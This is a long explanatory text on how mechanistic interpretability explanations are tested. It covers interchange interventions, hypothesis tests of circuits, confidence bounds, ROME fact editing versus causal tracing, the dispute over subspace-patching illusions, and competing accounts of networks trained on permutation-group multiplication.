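Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability work within months. He thinks others avoided it because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, and he believes the explanations are in fact bad. However, a reply to his review said that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a similar test.

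### Interchange interventions and a small addition example

Causal scrubbing only makes replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. An interchange intervention can also test whether a replacement changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford have developed this approach since 2020, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces it from an early study of how language models handle negation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalises the theory behind the approach, which treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

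Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a + b + c$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $a + b$, stores the result at some location, and then adds $c$. The researcher runs the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the activation at that location with the value it takes on a source input, 4 + 5 + 7. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

Other hypotheses predict different outputs. If the location held only $a$, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held $b + c$, the output would be 1 + (5 + 7) = 13, and if the network didn't use the location at all, the output would stay at 6.

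The researcher repeats this with many random pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output exactly equals the algorithm's:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr\left[N_{\text{swap}}(\text{base}, \text{source}) = A_{\text{swap}}(\text{base}, \text{source})\right]$$

where $N$ is the network and $A$ the algorithm, each with the matching value swapped in. If 930 of 1,000 swaps give the predicted sum, the accuracy is 93%.

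This score should be compared with the score of a location that the network ignores, rather than with zero. With digits drawn evenly from 0 to 9, such a location would score 6.7%, because the two inputs have the same $a + b$ that often by chance. In a task with only two possible answers, it could easily score 50% or more.

Even if every swap gave the predicted answer, that wouldn't show that the network has already added $a$ and $b$ at that location. It could hold the two numbers separately there and add them later. More generally, the test compares only final outputs. Erik points out that an explanation with invented intermediate steps can therefore pass, as long as those steps never affect the output.

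Swapping one value at a time can also miss errors in an explanation. Erik describes a network that contains five copies of the same computation and outputs the majority answer. An explanation that wrongly gives the copies different jobs can pass every one of these swaps, because the four unchanged copies still determine the output. Newer versions of the method swap several values at once, which exposes the mistake.

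High interchange accuracy is also weaker evidence if the researcher searched widely for a location that would pass. Later versions of the test learn subspaces (combinations of directions within an activation) instead of using a location chosen in advance. Researchers have reached high interchange accuracy this way even on untrained networks.

Erik finds that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions each accept some explanations that the other rejects, so passing both is better than passing one. However, both evaluate an explanation by its final output, so they can share errors.

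### Comparing circuits with random circuits

The methods above test what a circuit computes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) instead develops statistical tests of whether a set of edges qualifies as a circuit at all. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement the researcher assumes is true until the data make it implausible.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Outcome that favours the circuit |
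|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full model on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%) | The data don't reject it |
| Independence | After the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's score on an input is unrelated to the intact model's score | The data don't reject it |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time | The data don't reject it for any edge |
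| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | The data reject it |
| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90% of the time | The data reject it |

For the last two tests, Shi and colleagues built random circuits by tracing random paths from the model's input to its output until they had enough edges. They used 100 random circuits for each comparison. For minimality, they needed examples of irrelevant edges, so they added a random path to the circuit, then removed one of the path's edges and measured the effect. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit, and assumed the added paths were irrelevant.

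They tested six circuits. Two are in transformers built by compiling programs. One of these, which Miller and colleagues also used, calculates the proportion of "x" tokens, and the other reverses a sequence. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models: the induction circuit, the indirect object circuit, one that picks a later year than the one in the prompt ("greater-than"), and one that completes variable names in Python documentation ("docstring"). The last two columns of the table give the results of the partial necessity test with two kinds of random circuit.

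| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Worse to ablate than random edges outside it | Worse to ablate than random edges from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (built) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reversal (built) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
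| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues list it as minimal in their main results but report in their appendix that over half of its edges do not stand out from the random ones. The two built circuits pass equivalence by construction, since they perform identically to the full model.

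None of the discovered circuits came close to equivalence. The indirect object circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three did so on 10% or less. But the test counts only how often a circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. It would therefore pass a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest, even though it fails one that is slightly worse on every prompt.

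The discovered circuits did better on sufficiency. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits with 30%. This rules out that any similar set of edges would have done as well. The test is still fairly easy to pass, because a random circuit can fail if it lacks one essential edge, however many others it has. The greater-than circuit passed easily, yet Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its edges without making it less faithful. They could remove about 20% of the indirect object circuit's edges with the same result.

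In the partial necessity test, when ablated values were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the indirect object or greater-than circuit. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit can't establish its quality by itself, because artefacts of the data affect the measurement.

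The induction circuit did best of the four, but the choice of ablation may account for some of its advantage. Its main results come from zero ablation, while those for the other three come from corrupted prompts. Its good results don't conflict with the 35% from causal scrubbing, because Shi and colleagues tested which edges matter, while Redwood Research tested a detailed account of what passes along them.

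A pass on any of the first three tests should also be interpreted with care, because it means only that the test didn't reject the null hypothesis. A small or noisy dataset makes a pass more likely, whether or not the circuit is good. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault, and their induction dataset had only 40 sequences.

### Worst-case inputs and repeated checking

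Any of these tests can miss rare failures when its scores are averaged over prompts. If a circuit matches the model on 99% of prompts and gives the opposite answer on the other 1%, its average score will barely drop. Those failures may be acceptable for a rough account of the mechanism, but not for predicting when a safety behaviour will fail.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for the inputs on which circuit and model differ most, and the indirect object circuit's failures on ordinary sentences count directly against the claim that it explains the task. The search can only refute a circuit, however. If it finds no bad input, the circuit may be sound or the search may have missed the failures. The worst input found also says little about how common such failures are.

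Searching for failures makes the average harder to estimate, because a sample full of suspected failures does not represent the original task. Analysts can bias the average in the other direction by checking the score as runs come in and stopping when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes error bounds that allow for both practices.

The analyst first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. For a number of runs fixed in advance, a standard bound says how many are needed to estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $\delta$ of being wrong:

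$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs. This guarantee doesn't hold if the analyst checks the estimate after every run and may stop at any point, since each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true average, so the analyst can stop at any time.

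One way to build the sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against each possible value of the average. A value drops out of the interval once the gambler has turned 1 dollar into 20 by betting against it. The true value has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping out. In Asiaee's experiments, this approach often needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler sequence that ignores how much the scores vary.

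To search for failures, the analyst mixes targeted interventions with ones drawn from the original distribution, then gives the targeted ones less weight in the average so that the estimate still applies to the original claim. In the experiments, this was more useful for finding failures than for confirming high scores, which sometimes took twice as many runs.

These guarantees cover repeated checks of a single quantity chosen beforehand. An analyst who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 20 circuits and an overall error of 5%, each circuit is allowed 0.25%. Asiaee recommends reporting the corrected intervals alongside the raw scores.

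The bounds also apply only to the declared interventions. Asiaee tested compressed versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, swapping each retained hidden unit between two images with a fixed probability. At a probability of 10%, the best version agreed with the original network 99% of the time, but at 50% the same version agreed only 69% of the time. A reader who saw only the first figure would be too optimistic about harsher interventions.

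Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads on the indirect object task by restoring their clean activations in a corrupted run. All of them recovered about 96% or 97% of the behaviour, and the smallest, made up of three name movers, passed a 95% threshold after 840 runs. But those three heads act late in the model, so their clean activations already include the results of earlier heads' computations. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so it doesn't show when a circuit overshoots. The bound supports the 96% figure as a measurement, but a high score here doesn't show that three heads explain how GPT-2 small finds the right name.

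## Fact editing and the dispute over subspace patching

The tests described so far change a network's activations for a single run. A researcher who thinks they know where a model stores a piece of information can also try to rewrite it permanently by changing the weights there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then edited facts at that location. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the location, but later experiments found that edits work about as well in layers where patching doesn't locate the fact.

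### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Causal tracing, the locating method, is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a corrupted prompt. The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject in "The Space Needle is in downtown", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researcher then restores the clean activation at one token and layer. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the tracing effect of that location.

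Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues held the later MLP outputs at their noisy values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect. They proposed that the middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject when they process the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

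Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a lookup table. The layer's hidden activation is the key, and multiplying it by $W$ gives the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, the researcher:

1. averages the hidden activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 random prefixes, which gives the key $k_*$;
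2. searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what sort of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be;
3. changes $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$W' = W + ab^\top, \qquad a = v_* - Wk_*, \qquad b = \frac{C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how the layer's hidden activations vary on ordinary text. For any activation $h$, the edit adds $a$, scaled by the number $b \cdot h$, to the layer's output.

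Meng and colleagues tried this with 7,500 false statements. The new answer became more probable than the old one almost every time, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. They also varied the location of the edit, and found that edits generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

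Two different procedures, one that adds noise and restores activations and one that rewrites weights, pointed to the same region. But the paper also conjectures that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact, not that it held the fact before the edit.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing after averaging each over many facts. Both averages could peak in the middle layers even if edits to individual facts worked no better at the layers where tracing located those facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalls correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability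 of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. To measure the tracing effect at a layer, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time.

The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default layer in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

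Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and over 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The failures at the last layer presumably account for much of the 94.7%. However, the result also held for scores based on rephrased prompts and similar subjects, for a second dataset and for GPT-2 XL. Because edits work at almost every layer, a successful edit can't confirm which layer held the fact.

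Hase and colleagues then tried to make the two procedures more similar. They erased facts, strengthened them, and in one variant trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject, as in causal tracing. Across all the variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. In their view, tracing still shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer, and a strong edit in one layer may override what several others contribute.

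Tracing may also give inconsistent locations for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located "Paris" at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt about the Eiffel Tower was worded. A measure that varies this much would correlate weakly with anything, though this result comes from only three prompts for one fact, and the location of a second fact shifted by four layers.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, removing MLP layers and a gradient-based method largely agreed on where each model recalls facts, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The layers tracing picked out matched the best layers for editing in one model (0.98) but much less well in the other (0.33). These comparisons are across layers, like the original one, so the match in the first model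 doesn't contradict the fact-by-fact result in GPT-J.

### Learning which direction to patch

An explanation for these easy edits came from a different line of work, on patching only part of an activation. A component often carries several kinds of information at once, each along its own direction. Patching the whole component swaps all of them. In subspace patching, the researcher swaps only what lies along a chosen direction or set of directions. With a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

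$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

The patched activation matches A's along $v$ and B's in every other direction.

Finding $v$ is difficult. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns $v$ through interchange interventions. DAS rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps the first few between two inputs, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the proposed algorithm's predictions. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

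The first version of distributed alignment search required the researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap. A later version, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns this number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the coordinates that aren't swapped as holding activity that doesn't matter to the behaviour.

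DAS can find variables that a search through individual neurons would miss. The original study found perfect alignments for two simple tasks, which tested equality and whether one word entails another. But the perfect score for entailment left some doubt about what the network represented, because the researchers could break that representation down further into the identities of the words.

### How a patch can create the feature it seems to find

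DAS selects a direction based on how patching it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can have the desired effect even if the network never uses that direction.

Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates, $(x, y)$. The first, $x$, is 2 on prompt A and −2 on prompt B, but it is disconnected, so it has no effect on later layers. The second, $y$, is dormant. A positive value would push the model towards A's answer and a negative value towards B's, but $y$ is 0 on both prompts. The component therefore contributes nothing to the difference between the two answers.

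Now the researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections are $\sqrt{2}$ for A and $-\sqrt{2}$ for B. The difference is $2\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying it by $v$ gives $(2, 2)$. Adding this to B's activation gives $(-2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)$.

| What the researcher copies from A into B | Patched activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ only | (2, 0) | 0 |
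| $y$ only | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 2) | 2 |

The patch has written half of the difference in $x$ into $y$. Patching from B into A gives $(0, -2)$, which pushes towards B's answer, so in both directions the diagonal behaves like a real feature that controls the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Misleading directions are likely to occur in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations, which its output matrix maps to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. If two attention heads communicate through the residual stream, any MLP layer between them also receives the signal. Its hidden activations will probably vary with the signal, even if its output does not. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most MLP layers between communicating heads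 to contain a misleading direction.

They tested this on the indirect object task. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to look for this signal in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after that layer. They patched between sentences with the same names in opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong name the higher logit. If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

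| What the researcher patches | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction learned in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction learned in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

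Patching one direction in the MLP has a large effect, while patching the whole activation slightly helps the model, as in the invented example. Most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. This doesn't happen with the direction in the residual stream, and the S-inhibition heads are the only heads whose contribution to that direction depends on the order of the names. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test used new names, places and sentence templates.

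Makelov and colleagues then put an MLP with random weights in the same position. They patched it and added only the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. DAS found a direction in the random MLP with an even stronger effect. This is the best evidence that the effect depends on the layer's position and not on anything the layer learned.

### From a patch to an edit

A one-direction patch and a ROME edit change an MLP layer's output in nearly the same way. The patch adds $(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,Wv$, and the edit adds $(b \cdot h)\,a$. For any patch, a researcher can choose

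$$a = (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,Wv, \qquad b \cdot h_B = 1$$

and get an edit with an identical effect at that token. If the patch works by waking a dormant direction, so does the edit.

Makelov and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with real ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and looking for subspace interventions that matched them. They found interventions that closely matched the edits in layers 20 to 35. Removing the disconnected part of these interventions reduced their success score to below 0.001. The interventions differed from ordinary patches, which were too weak to match the edits. The researchers allowed $v$ to have a length greater than 1, and they removed the activation's projection onto $v$ instead of replacing it with the projection from another prompt.

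An edit can legitimately open a new path, since its purpose is to change the model. The middle layers may store facts, but a successful edit to a layer isn't a reason to think the fact was there beforehand. Many layers contain a disconnected direction and a dormant one that an edit can use, whether or not those layers store the fact. This gives a mechanism for what Hase and colleagues observed.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

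Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Inputs make a network's activations vary in certain directions, and some of that variation can lie in directions the next matrix ignores. A direction can therefore represent a feature faithfully and still have a large disconnected part. If so, the direction isn't necessarily spurious when patching along it loses its effect once that part is removed.

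Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, its three hidden units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which is $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the real carrier of $x$ and the diagonal of the first two as the illusion, although patching either has the same effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues removed the third unit's disconnected part, only 20% of the effect remained, so the test would reject a direction that both sides consider genuine.

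The 20% figure depends on whether the researcher rescales the direction after removing part of it. The removal shortens the direction, and the patching formula assumes a length of 1. With rescaling, which the original code does, 100% of the effect survives. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss of effect worse, but in this network it eliminates the loss. Even so, the test can't distinguish the genuine unit from the supposedly illusory diagonal, which also keeps 100% because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine unit.

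So the removal test can't identify the illusion in the example designed to illustrate it. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units makes the diagonal the carrier. Patching the diagonal creates a state that no input produces, but that alone isn't a reason to reject it, because patching the third unit also creates such a state, $(x, 0, x')$.

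The original paper's defence is that heads and MLP layers in a real model are separate parts that do different jobs, so a researcher can't freely rotate across them. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the layer 8 MLP contains two real signals about name order that cancel out, because the same reasoning would put cancelling signals in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating heads. The random-weight experiment makes it even less likely that training produced such signals.

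Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. They interpret the interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find the signal in the MLP with DAS. In earlier work on another model, they had seen about 85%. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

This is true, but the effect here was larger than that. The average logit difference was about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall cuts the odds on the right name from roughly 27 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that a single component in a circuit with several parallel parts may rarely switch the answer alone. Requiring high interchange accuracy would have prevented the false conclusion in this case, but at the risk of dismissing real components that make partial contributions.

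Their objection to the experiments on factual recall is stronger. There, Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts, so DAS only had to learn to return the other prompt's answer. That is weak evidence about how a model recalls facts. The criticism doesn't apply to the indirect object results, which used separate test sentences, or to the analysis that started from ROME edits.

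### Later work and the checks both sides use

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine, also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream at the same site (140.7% against 123.6%). A larger effect alone therefore can't disqualify a direction. The MLP case is more suspicious because the whole activation had almost no effect, and that effect was of the opposite sign. The paper also explains that checking for unusually large activations won't catch the problem, because a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than the natural difference between the two prompts. In the invented example above, the patched activation has length 2, the same as both originals.

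Another approach is to choose directions without regard to their effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that carry as little information about one another as possible, and uses patching only afterwards. This should exclude the diagonal, because the values along it and the opposite diagonal both depend on $x$, so either can be inferred from the other. The study also patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise, because no earlier component can bypass it at that token.

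The two sides' practice overlaps, though they haven't published a joint protocol. Both recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. Both report how often the answer switches, and Wu and colleagues also welcome logit-based measures. Both check a learned direction against evidence about the surrounding components. Wu and colleagues left out the heads of layer 8 one at a time and found that heads 6 and 10 mattered most, which matches the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Their interchange accuracies, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, also agree with the original results.

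The two groups would still disagree about a direction that has an effect when patched even though patching the whole component has none. Wu and colleagues report one such case as a success for DAS, which found the correct name with 13% accuracy in the outputs of the attention heads, where ordinary patching scored 0%. By the reasoning of Makelov and colleagues, that gap is why one would need evidence that the network uses the direction when nobody is patching it.

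## Rival explanations of networks trained on group multiplication

Two teams trained the same network, which had a single hidden layer, on the same task and disagreed about which algorithm it had learned. They could run this network on every possible input, whereas the models in the dispute over DAS were too large for anyone to examine completely.

### Multiplying permutations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into another element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. When three or more elements are combined in a given order, the result does not depend on which neighboring pair is combined first.

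The six ways to reorder three cards form a group. Swapping the first two cards turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Together, the two swaps move the first card to the end, which is another of the six reorderings. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters. In this group, multiplication means doing one reordering after another, and the product is the single reordering that results.

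Most of the experiments use S5, the group of 120 ways to reorder five cards. The network receives labels for two reorderings and must output the label of their product. The input contains no information about what the labels mean. There are only 14,400 possible pairs.

For inputs $x$ and $y$, each hidden neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}[l(x) + r(y)]$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies this value by a weight $u(z)$ and adds the result to the logit of each possible answer $z$. A neuron therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers. An explanation has to describe what the lists contain and how 128 such neurons together produce the right answer.

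### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, based their explanation on representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element of the group so that multiplying matrices mirrors multiplying elements, which means $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The sign representation of S5 uses a single number, +1 for reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices. Their proposed algorithm has three steps:

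1. The embeddings convert the inputs into $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies these matrices to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when $c = ab$.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only the 17 of 120 available dimensions that these two representations require. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.80 expected from random guessing. Removing the part that matched the sign representation's $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss only to 0.0009, and removing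 the parts that matched neither did not raise it. They found similar patterns in seven groups and in small transformers.

The evidence for the second step was weaker. The $\rho(ab)$ terms accounted for 11.3% of the variance in the neurons associated with the standard representation, and the team worked through the multiplication explicitly only in the one-number case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same experimental setup and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups. For example, the 24 reorderings that leave the first card in place form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of places 1 and 5 gives the 24 reorderings that move the first card to place 5. Such a shifted copy of a subgroup is called a coset.

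One of their examples is a neuron that tests for this coset. In terms of cards, the first reordering moves the card in place 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves a card from some place to place 5. If the second takes its card from that intermediate place, the product moves the card in place 1 to place 5.

The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It adds the value of the place where the first reordering puts the card and subtracts the value of the place from which the second takes a card. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If they are places 2 and 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron fires and lowers the logits of the 24 answers in the coset relative to the others. If they are places 4 and 2, the result is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so another neuron with the opposite signs has to cover that case. There are 25 such tests, one for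 each pair of starting and finishing places, and together they identify the answer.

Across 228 networks trained on S5 or the larger group S6, sorting the inputs into cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in over 99.2% of neurons, usually to almost nothing. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons without this property, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. The output weights of neurons that tested for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons that shared only the type of subgroup.

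The team found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the one-dimensional sign representation. They argued that the logits would match the traces even without it, because the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both a possible answer and the correct one, and this count correlates with the trace.

Each team's ablations supported its own explanation, but they couldn't distinguish between the two algorithms, because nearly every neuron has both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Removing what matters under one explanation therefore also removes most of what matters under the other.

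### Two descriptions of the same neurons

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how the two patterns fit together. (This is not the Wu team that defended DAS.) The group of reorderings of four cards illustrates their idea. One representation of this group treats each reordering as a rotation or reflection that moves the four corners of a tetrahedron onto one another. For S5, the corresponding shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions.

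In their account, the numbers in a neuron's input lists have the form

$$f(g) = a^\top \rho(g)\, b$$

where $b$ is a corner of the shape and $a$ is a fixed direction. The formula moves the corner with the matrix $\rho(g)$ and measures how far it then lies along $a$. This is a combination of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also has the same value for all elements that move $b$ to the same corner, and those elements form a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved the converse too: any list with both patterns has this form.

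They also explained how the neurons work together, which the earlier accounts had left partly open. For each ordered pair of corners $b$ and $b'$, the network has a neuron, or several that act as one, and all of them use the same direction $a$. Their combined contribution to the logit of $z$ simplifies to

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \; \text{ReLU}\left[a^\top (b - b')\right]$$

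The inputs and the answer appear only in the combination $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity when $z$ is correct. The largest penalties would then come from pairs in which $b$ and $b'$ are the same corner, but the ReLU term is zero for those pairs. When $z$ is wrong, large penalties can fall on pairs whose ReLU term is positive. Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer gets the highest score for some representations, including the standard one.

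Their explanation also solved a puzzle from the original study, which was why the networks learn one of S5's two representations with 4×4 matrices much more often than the other. The smallest suitable shape has 5 corners for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

Both earlier teams had therefore described individual neurons correctly but explained the algorithm incompletely. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite this outcome in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* when they call for audits of such claims.

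Stander and colleagues tried to confirm their algorithm by breaking the network in specific ways, and every result matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the count restarts at 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that the coset algorithm could use. These networks therefore serve as null models, which are networks known to lack the claimed mechanism.

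| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The interventions had effects in the same direction in both groups. Stander and colleagues had counted one of them, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, as evidence against the matrix account, because it reduced the loss and that account gave no reason to expect this. Wu and colleagues found a more general explanation. ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value, and the first halves cancel when the network adds up its neurons. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the activations, which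 makes an already accurate network more confident. These successful predictions did little to support the coset algorithm, although a failed one could have ruled it out.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues also used another test, the compact proof, in which the researcher uses the explanation to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed the method on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network leads to shorter proofs.

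Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without any explanation. A compact proof has to be cheaper than that, and its guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. For the group networks, the program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it finds the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
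3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. It counts the pair as correct only if the margin is greater than this limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is 5. If the logits can differ by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they can differ by up to 6, the program doesn't count the pair, even though the network may be right. The guaranteed accuracy can therefore be lower than the network's true accuracy, but never higher. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by the qualities of a good explanation, notes that this method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity.

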